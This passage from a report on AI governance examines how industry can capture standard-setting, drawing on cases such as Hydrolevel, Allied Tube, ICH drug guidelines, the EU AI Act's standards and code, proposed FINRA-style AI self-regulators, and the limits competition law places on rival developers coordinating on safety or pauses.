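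Paying opponents also takes time, which officials may feel they lack when AI is moving quickly. But inviting them late can waste the money. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the period before a proposal exists is probably the most important, because it determines what the draft will look like, and Lall reached a similar conclusion about Basel II. If the council hires its critic after officials have settled on ten days, the critic has to argue for changing a rule that A only has to defend.

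## Letting firms help write standards and codes

When a regulator lets companies draft a rule instead of only advising on it, the companies choose the wording and everyone else has to argue for changes. Regulators often accept this because laws leave out technical detail. If a law requires developers to test their models "adequately" for hacking ability, for example, somebody has to decide which tests count, who may run them and what result is a pass.

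Those decisions often end up in a standard, which is a technical specification that interested parties agree on, or in a code of practice, which describes how to comply with a particular law. Companies are usually free to ignore either one, but in practice a standard becomes hard to avoid once a law refers to it or a regulator presumes that anyone who follows it is obeying the law.

### How a standards body reaches agreement

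Standards bodies have long had to write rules with competitors in the room. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a non-profit that accredits American standards writers, requires a procedure with five main parts:

- Open entry. Anyone whom the standard would directly affect can take part, and the body must announce new projects publicly.
- Balance. No single interest should dominate. ANSI's traditional yardstick for safety standards is that no interest group holds more than a third of the votes.
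- Consensus. A bare majority is not enough. A typical rule is that most members must vote and two-thirds of those voting must approve.
- Written answers to objections. The body has to reply to each objection, and if it can't satisfy the objector, it shows the dispute to all the voters, who can then change their votes.
- Appeal. Someone who thinks the body broke its own procedure can take the complaint to an impartial panel.

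The five frontier developers hold a third of the council's fifteen seats, so they would just meet the yardstick for balance. They would fail it if the three members who depend on their money were counted with them. Under a two-thirds rule, the sixty-day testing standard would need ten votes to pass. The five developers could not block it alone, but they could with one more vote against it.

Written answers do the most to limit capture. If A proposes ten days and a university member asks for the test records, the drafters have to reply in writing, and anyone can later judge the reply. Open entry is the weak point, because drafting can take years and F, though entitled to attend, may have no engineer to spare.

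### A reply on official notepaper

Two cases that reached the US Supreme Court show how a competitor can misuse a standards body. The first involved the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose safety code for boilers was law in 46 states. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a small rival, sold one with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

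John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and a colleague met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurance company, and the three planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who could answer it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. His reply, on ASME letterhead, suggested that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

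Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 ASME sent a second letter saying that the code did not prohibit time delays. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business. It sued under competition law. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, ruling that a standards body is responsible for what its volunteers do with the authority it appears to have given them, even if it does not know about or benefit from their actions. The majority reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse, and that the threat of damages would make it try.

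Procedures for drafting a code are not enough, because a company can also get what it wants from an official interpretation. In the boiler code case, nobody had changed the text. The risk would be the same if an engineer from A answered questions about the council's testing standard and told F's customers that F's cheaper test "may not" qualify. At least two people without a stake should approve each answer, and the body should publish it with the name of whoever asked. The EU's Signatory Taskforce, where companies and the AI Office discuss what a code means, needs the same precautions.

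### A packed meeting

The second case shows how a company can follow the procedure and still defeat its purpose. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit (tubing that protects electrical wires), asked the association to approve its product. An expert panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

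Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube alone signed up 155, including the wife of one of its sales directors. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits gave a technical reason for opposing the plastic. The proposal lost 394 to 390. If all 230 recruits voted no, it would have passed 390 to 164 without them.

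Indian Head appealed within the association and lost, because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. It then sued, and a jury put its lost profits at $3.8 million, which the law triples.

American competition law generally lets companies ask the government for rules that hurt their rivals. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied Tube argued that this protection covered a vote on a private association's code, since so many governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association's members included competitors with a financial interest in the result. A company that helps decide a standard in such a body is not protected from liability for the harm the standard does in the market apart from its adoption by governments. The Court added that companies remain free to argue for their position with accurate scientific evidence.

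A standards body can make packing harder by making new members wait several months to vote and by capping votes by interest group instead of by company. The Court's distinction between arguing and deciding is also useful for AI regulators. A's engineers can present test results to the people writing a standard, but they should not help decide whether F's method qualifies.

### Drug companies help draft, regulators adopt

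Medicines regulators found a way to use company experts as drafters without giving them the final decision. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes technical guidelines on testing drugs. It has since admitted regulators from other countries. Its procedure has five steps:

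1. Experts from regulators and industry draft a technical document together and try to reach consensus.
2. All the members, including industry, confirm that consensus. The regulators alone then endorse a draft guideline.
3. The regulators consult the public in their own countries and revise the draft. If an industry expert led the first stage, a regulator's expert takes over.
4. The regulators alone adopt the final text.
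5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law.

One of these guidelines deals with a question much like the council's. It sets how long companies should test a drug on animals before people take it for long periods. For animals other than rodents, usually dogs, American regulators had asked for twelve months and European law accepted six. The working group examined drugs for which longer studies had revealed something new, and the 1998 guideline set nine months for most cases. Officials could use the same kind of record to judge A's claim about ten days.

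The ICH process does not stop industry from setting the agenda. Its members are regulators and industry associations, so no patient group helps write the first draft, and the public sees a text that regulators and industry have already agreed on. The sociologist John Abraham has long argued that harmonisation lowered testing requirements. Regulators can use their final say well only if they know enough to reject a draft. Drug agencies employ many scientists who can do that, while some AI regulators have only a few.

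### Who writes the standards for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts them. If the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

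Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the committee in January 2025. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. The count does not show that AI developers have a majority, because it groups them with firms that only use or advise on AI. It does show that companies and consultancies can spare more people for the work than civil society groups can.

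Each country's national standards body sends a delegation and casts that country's vote on the finished standards. Companies have no direct vote, so they have to persuade a delegation. A 2022 change to EU law requires national bodies to make these decisions for standards that the Commission requests, partly to limit the influence of large companies from outside the EU. Groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment get EU funding to take part, but they have no national vote.

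The committee has run late. The Commission's original deadline was April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, only went out for public comment that October. CEN and CENELEC then adopted emergency measures that let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and let a standard that did well in the public comment vote skip the final formal vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for delaying the Act's rules on high-risk AI.

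The emergency measures saved time by weakening safeguards. A smaller drafting group is easier for one company to influence, and without a second vote, critics have one fewer chance to object. The delay also helped companies that wanted the rules to apply later. That is not evidence that anyone worked slowly on purpose, but a regulator that hands drafting to industry should have its own text ready in case the industry draft is late.

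### How the EU drafted its code for general-purpose models

The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as the work of independent experts in a process open to many kinds of stakeholder. The AI Office appointed 13 academics and other specialists to chair four working groups and write the code. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part, and the first full meeting was in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts and took comments on each before the final version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

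The model providers (the companies that would have to follow the Code) had separate workshops with the chairs during each round of drafting. Everyone else mostly sent written comments or attended large online meetings. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

The Commission said that the Code is addressed to the providers, so the drafters needed to hear from them directly. It had announced the workshops in its plan for the process and promised to share the minutes with all participants. This is a reasonable defence of holding the workshops, because only the providers know whether a testing requirement is workable, and some of them would not discuss their methods in front of 1,000 people. But the minutes are a weak substitute for attending, because a participant who reads about a claim afterwards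 cannot question it when it is made.

It is harder to say whether the extra access changed the Code. Campaigners objected when the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every provider of the most advanced models must assess to a list of optional ones. This moved the Code towards what industry wanted. The public drafts show the change but not who asked for it, so the evidence doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final version, saying that it went beyond the Act.

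The drafters could have answered much of the complaint by adding a short note to each important change, explaining the reason and naming the participants who requested the change. They could also have held as many workshops with independent testers and civil society groups as with firms.

The Commission and the AI Board both had to confirm that the Code was adequate before companies could use it to demonstrate compliance, so officials had the last word, as in the ICH. But they approved a finished text, and rejecting it would have left companies without a code three weeks before their legal duties began. A regulator in that position has much less freedom than it appears to, so officials should read each draft closely and state their objections early.

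### FINRA and the plans to copy it

In 2026 several people proposed giving the AI industry a much larger role, in which a body funded by companies would both write and enforce the rules. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation.

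Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in April. On 25 June, Google called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, said it would set safety standards and check voluntary independent audits.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He suggested a federally overseen standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. He told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year, with a majority of independent board members. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first volunteer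 their models for testing up to thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis's rivals favored other forms of oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, similar to the agency that regulates aviation, while OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman still called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful".

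Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal, which carried the story, noted that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would fund the regulator or how it would assess models.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Government supervisor | Would taking part be compulsory? |
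|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2026 | Industry | A federal agency | Audits voluntary |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Mostly the leading developers | Federal government | Voluntary at first, compulsory later |
| Treasury plan, July 2026 | Undecided | SEC | Unclear |
| Thomas, July 2026 | A levy on companies that sell computing power | A new agency in the Commerce Department | Yes, by law |

### What supervision by the SEC prevents

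The SEC's main power is over the text of the rules. It must generally approve FINRA's rules, and it can also change or delete them. If large brokers wrote a rule to shut out small ones, they would have to defend it in public before the SEC, and the small firms could object. This limits the kind of capture that worried Stigler.

The SEC also hears appeals from firms that FINRA disciplines, and those firms can then appeal to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court, ruling on a challenge by Alpine Securities, objected to a procedure that let FINRA expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge by Alpine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

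Supervision does much less about inaction, because if FINRA leaves a rule unwritten or a case unopened, there is no text to approve and no punishment to appeal. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a consultancy that advises securities litigators found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

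The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, has a worse record. It was supposed to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market under the SEC's supervision. In 1994 two outside economists showed that those dealers were avoiding certain price steps, which kept trading costs high for investors. The SEC acted only after the economists published this evidence. In 1996 it found that the association had failed to police the dealers and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

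A board with a public majority can still favor industry. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If one public governor regularly sides with industry, the board is tied, and if two do, industry has a majority. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call a gradual change of this kind "composition drift". It would be hard to spot from outside because the number of public seats would stay the same.

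The SEC would also be a less capable supervisor of AI than of brokers. Thomas points out that it has no experience testing models for cyber or biological dangers. If it had to approve a standard for measuring hacking ability, it would depend on explanations from the companies that wrote the standard, which would be informational capture of the supervisor as well.

### Arguments for an industry-funded body

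The best argument for a self-regulator is practical. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which a government agency cannot pay but an industry-funded body could. Such a body could also update its tests without waiting for money from Congress. It would also replace a system that nobody seemed to like. In June 2026, for example, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to disable a new model, then lifted them after informal negotiations.

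Thomas adds that an industry body may be more independent of politics than an agency. The Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but the president could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. Thomas also expects the companies to police each other, since each rule costs some more than others and at least one will want it enforced.

That last argument is less convincing for AI than for finance. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might start with a handful, as Joseph Hoefer notes in the Washington Examiner. In a body of five, each company would know that it would soon need the others' goodwill, and, as on the council, none would object to a rule that helped them all. Hoefer still favours a self-regulator, but he wants government to decide which companies it covers, and he wants it to expire after five years unless Congress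 renews it.

Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor could respond to inaction by ordering the body to propose a rule on a subject by a fixed date, and could write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate. It could also enforce the rules directly. In the electricity industry, a federal commission can already order the industry's reliability body to write a standard on a particular matter. Thomas would also have the supervisor, not the members, decide how large a model must be to come under the rules.

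Other parts of his design give companies more influence than they need. A candidate for an independent seat would need a majority of both the industry governors and the current independent governors. This would keep out people the industry does not respect, but it would also let developers veto a well-informed critic. Member companies would also lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules, which is how McDonnell & Miller got one of its own people onto the boiler subcommittee.

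### Arguments against

Much of the opposition concerns funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare a body that AI companies fund to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose splitting the work into three separately funded parts. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, with multi-year funding and guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not withdraw funding or access after a bad result.

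This split goes further than rearranging seats on a board, and it addresses the main risk in drafting. A company that pays for a testing tool gains little control over the result if someone else has decided what counts as a pass. The difficulty is finding outside money, because governments and charities would have to pay for scarce experts whom developers also want to hire.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele 2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the EU Code, told Kahn that a voluntary system would need a clear, precise plan for becoming mandatory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

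Critics also worry about what the rules would cover. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A body that tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons may do that well but ignore privacy or jobs. Axios notes that certification would also be much harder for startups and open-source developers than for large companies.

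### From a supervised body to a private one

The federal version has stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the most advanced developers. The order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang contributed, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

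On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

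The three companies want the new body to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. They had not decided whether it would run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre. Meta and most open-source developers would probably not face assessment in the first round, but the body's standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry fear that open-source developers will have no say in writing those standards.

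By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the authority had started work or that the White House had revived the draft order. Meanwhile, the White House accord commits six companies to hiring their own auditors. If the new authority later certified those auditors, the companies under audit would influence both which auditors were certified and which were hired.

Pressure for a larger industry role is also growing in Europe. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue for industry practices that develop alongside government oversight.

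The planned authority would depend on industry as FINRA does, but without a government supervisor, which would make it legally more like the two private associations in the Supreme Court cases. Under *Hydrolevel*, it could have to pay damages if an engineer on loan from one developer used the authority's name against a competitor. Under *Allied Tube*, its founders could not expect special protection from competition law if they voted for a standard that kept rivals out of the market. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from competition law. Such an exemption should cover only rules that a public supervisor has approved, because otherwise it would remove one of the few reasons the authority has to control its members.

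An AI regulator may still find the authority's standards useful. It should treat them as the ICH's regulators treat a draft that industry experts helped write, by publishing the text, inviting smaller developers and critics to comment, rerunning the tests behind it, and adopting only the parts that hold up.

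## Keeping meetings of rival firms within competition law

Companies that draft a standard together, or advise a regulator on one, have to talk to each other. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rivals may agree on in those talks and what they may tell each other. It applies to the five developers on the council just as it would to cement makers, and it covers informal conversations during breaks as well as the meetings themselves.

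### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Anyone who sues under it has to show that separate companies made an agreement that restrained competition.

The companies need not have written the agreement down or even discussed it. In the 1930s a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight and asking them to insist on minimum ticket prices at other cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors discussed it with each other, but they did much of what the chain asked. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that this was enough to make an illegal agreement, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation. A company that copies a rival's public behaviour on its own initiative is within the law, because it has agreed to nothing.

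*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes two ways courts judge agreements that restrain competition. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including price-fixing and limits on output, as automatically illegal ("illegal per se"), and the companies cannot defend these by showing that they did no harm or had a good reason. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

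If B and C agree not to cut prices before the summer, the agreement is automatically illegal. If all five developers agree on a common form for reporting flaws, a court would weigh the effects and almost certainly approve it. An agreement that none of them will release a model without sixty days of testing is much harder to classify, because it may be meant to improve safety but takes the form of a promise between competitors to hold back products.

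Safety is a weak defence under either approach. An American engineers' society once banned competitive bidding in its code of ethics, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this, because a company that loses owes three times the damage. The Justice Department can also prosecute price-fixers, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

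Exchanging information can be enough to break American law as well. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard-box makers who had told each other, on request, the last price they had quoted to a customer. Together they sold about 90% of the boxes in the south-eastern states. The Court later made clear that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, so a judge has to look at the market. An exchange is most dangerous when there are few sellers and the information is recent, secret, specific to one company and about the future. If a delegate tells the council when A's next model will be ready, the exchange meets all of those conditions.

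### How one meeting can break European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", in which companies stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competing. It applies if the coordination has the object or effect of restricting competition. When the object is anti-competitive, the authorities do not have to prove any effect. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

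The EU Court of Justice explained in its 2009 T-Mobile Netherlands ruling how little contact between rivals can break competition law. In June 2001, representatives of the five companies with their own mobile networks in the Netherlands met and discussed cutting what they paid dealers for signing up new subscribers. The Dutch competition authority fined the companies. A Dutch court then asked whether this could be a concerted practice when the companies had met only once and had not discussed the prices that customers paid.

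The Court of Justice has held that exchanging information with a competitor has an anti-competitive object if it can remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what way the competitor will change its behaviour. The Court presumes that companies that stay in the market after such a meeting use what they learned, unless they prove otherwise, and this presumption can apply after a single meeting. In an earlier case about cement makers, the Court held that a company that attends an anti-competitive meeting without openly distancing itself leads the others to believe that it agrees.

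A's delegate could therefore create legal trouble for every member of the council by saying that A will not launch before the autumn. B, C, D and E did not ask for the information, but if they stay silent and carry on doing business, they will have to prove that they ignored it.

Technical meetings about a public good can also turn into a cartel. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over German carmakers' meetings about a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car could go between refills. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but each now knew that the others would not go beyond the legal requirement. Daimler took part too but paid no fine because it reported the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which joint work was acceptable, such as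 designing a common nozzle for the tanks.

Five developers who agree that ten days of testing is enough would be doing something similar, even if each obeyed every safety law, because the agreement would remove their reason to test for longer than their rivals.

Article 101 allows companies to justify a restriction of competition if they prove that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. This allows somewhat more room for a safety argument than American law does, but companies seldom know whether their justification holds until an authority investigates.

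### Why an official in the room is no general defence

A conversation is not lawful just because a regulator called the meeting and sat through it, though members of an advisory body may assume that it is. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have rejected that argument. In the 1930s, large American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling. When prosecutors charged them, they said that federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from officials gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had laid down a way to get immunity and they had not used it.

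European institutions reached a similar result in a case about French beef. In October 2001, with beef sales collapsing because of mad cow disease, federations of farmers and slaughterhouses agreed on minimum prices for cattle. The agriculture minister had pressed them to reach a deal. The Commission fined the federations anyway, though it reduced the fines because of this pressure, and the EU courts upheld its finding.

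Companies are protected from competition law when another law requires the conduct. If the regulator adopts the sixty-day rule, A to E must all delay their models, and there is no agreement to punish. They do not have this protection if they promise each other to follow the draft voluntarily while the regulator is still deciding. An official who asks for that promise, even with good intentions, puts them at legal risk.

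Congress can also create an exemption with conditions. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" between companies to deal with a threat to national defence, and companies that keep to the agreement get a defence against competition claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. A federal official must attend the meetings, and the government must keep full records. The official's presence helps only because Congress made it a condition of the exemption. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

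### What the right to petition protects

American law does let rivals jointly ask the government for a rule, and Allied Tube tried to claim that protection for its votes against plastic conduit. The protection comes from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Railways in the eastern states had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and politicians against heavy trucks, partly through groups that looked independent. They also persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The truckers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover genuine attempts to influence the government, even when the aim is to hurt a competitor.

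Thanks to *Noerr*, all five developers may tell the regulator, separately or together, that sixty days is too long. They may even argue for a rule that would ruin F. The protection has limits that matter for an advisory body:

- It covers asking for a rule, but not an agreement between competitors that takes effect without one. Allied Tube lost for this reason.
- It does not cover pressure through the market. In 1983 about a hundred Washington lawyers who defended poor clients refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city paid, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was automatically illegal. Developers who jointly refused to submit models for testing until the regulator shortened the rule would be doing much the same.
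- It does not cover a sham, such as a series of baseless complaints meant only to tie up a rival.

The protection also does not allow delegates to exchange business secrets while they prepare a joint letter. Two companies can agree that a rule is too expensive without learning each other's costs.

### What the Bank of England's chief dealers talked about

The Bank of England learned from its contacts with currency traders how badly a friendly forum can go wrong. It ran a committee for the foreign-exchange market in London, and in 2005 added a subgroup for the chief dealers of the large banks, which the Bank's own chief dealer chaired. The subgroup gave the Bank first-hand news from a lightly regulated market.

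One recurring subject was the "fix", a set of benchmark exchange rates calculated from trades in the minute around 4 p.m. Investment funds often ask banks to trade for them at whatever the fix turns out to be. A bank can profit if the rate moves the right way just beforehand. If it buys €200 million for its clients at an average of $1.3000 per euro, and the fix is then $1.3005, it charges the clients $100,000 more than it paid. Knowing rival banks' orders helps a dealer predict that movement, and dealers who act together can cause it.

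Minutes of a July 2006 meeting show that the subgroup heard of attempts to move the market at popular fixing times. Dealers also spoke of sharing information about client orders so that they could "match" them. Matching can be innocent, since a bank that has to buy euros at the fix and another that has to sell them can trade with each other and avoid disturbing the price. But in the same conversation, each bank learns what the other's clients are about to do. According to press reports, dealers discussed the practice with Bank officials at a meeting in April 2012, and one dealer wrote in notes that the officials had said it was not improper.

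In 2014 the Bank asked Lord Grabiner, a senior barrister, to investigate what its staff had known. His report that November found no evidence that any Bank official had taken part in unlawful or improper conduct, but it found that the Bank's chief dealer had known since at least May 2008 that traders were sharing client orders to match them. Since at least November 2012 the dealer had worried that this could involve collusion and put others in the market at a disadvantage, but he did not tell anyone more senior at the Bank. Lord Grabiner called this an error of judgement and did not think the dealer had acted in bad faith. The day before it published the report, the Bank dismissed him for breaking its internal policies.

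On the day the report came out, regulators in Britain, the United States and Switzerland fined six banks a total of about $4.3 billion over their conduct in the currency market. The following year, four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the dollar-euro exchange rate. In 2019 the European Commission fined five banks €1.07 billion because their traders had swapped information about orders, prices and positions in chatrooms. The Bank's knowledge of order-sharing did not protect any of these banks from penalties.

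The worst behaviour took place in private chatrooms, so nobody can say the subgroup caused it, and most of the traders would have known each other anyway. The chair did the damage by hearing about the practice and letting it pass. Dealers could take his silence as permission, and the Bank lost more than four years in which it could have warned the regulators. The chair of an AI council could make the same mistake after hearing two delegates compare launch plans, especially if the chair is a technical specialist with no training in competition law.

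### Why AI companies say the law stops safety work

AI companies have complained for years that competition law makes them afraid to cooperate on safety. Uncertainty about the law grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce it, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines, published in 2000, described "safety zones" for joint work that was unlikely to do harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the agencies withdrew them because they relied on outdated policy statements and had not kept up with the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

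The agencies have since asked the public what a replacement should contain, and several responses urged them to cover AI safety. They had not issued a replacement when Congress began considering a bill on the subject in July 2026, and competition experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

Companies say the legal uncertainty affects them most when they try to stop distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is often legitimate, but American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of using fake accounts to copy their models on a large scale. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, cites Anthropic's report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each company sees only the attempts on its own service, so sharing information would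 help all of them.

In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers fund. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee for a hearing on 4 June, the Forum's director asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, above all about distillation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he said at the hearing that the Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to spot distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

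The distinction between sharing information and agreeing how to act on it makes legal sense. If one firm tells another that certain accounts look fraudulent, and the second makes its own decision, they have exchanged information. If they agree to refuse service to the same customers, they have organised a boycott, which courts have sometimes treated as automatically illegal.

It is difficult to tell how much useful joint work the fear of breaking competition law prevents. The evidence comes mostly from companies and from people who want to change the law, and Just Security itself accepts that competition may also make companies reluctant to work together. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed an agreement on sharing vulnerabilities and threats. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, but Felstead suggests that legal worries may have kept them from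 testing unreleased ones. Engineers may also not bother to ask for a lawyer's permission if it takes weeks to get.

### The risk in an agreed pause

Felstead considers a coordinated pause in development the hardest case. He examines a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it and notify the others. They would then pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies bind themselves:

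- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the auditor triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the developers promise each other to pause, a court may see a plain limit on output and condemn it automatically.

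Features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. An unenforceable pause would be safer legally but would probably fail.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on frontier developers to slow down together. He recognised the legal problem and wrote that the government could help by mediating or by issuing a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, expressed support the same day. Altman then said that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

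Six days after the essay, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

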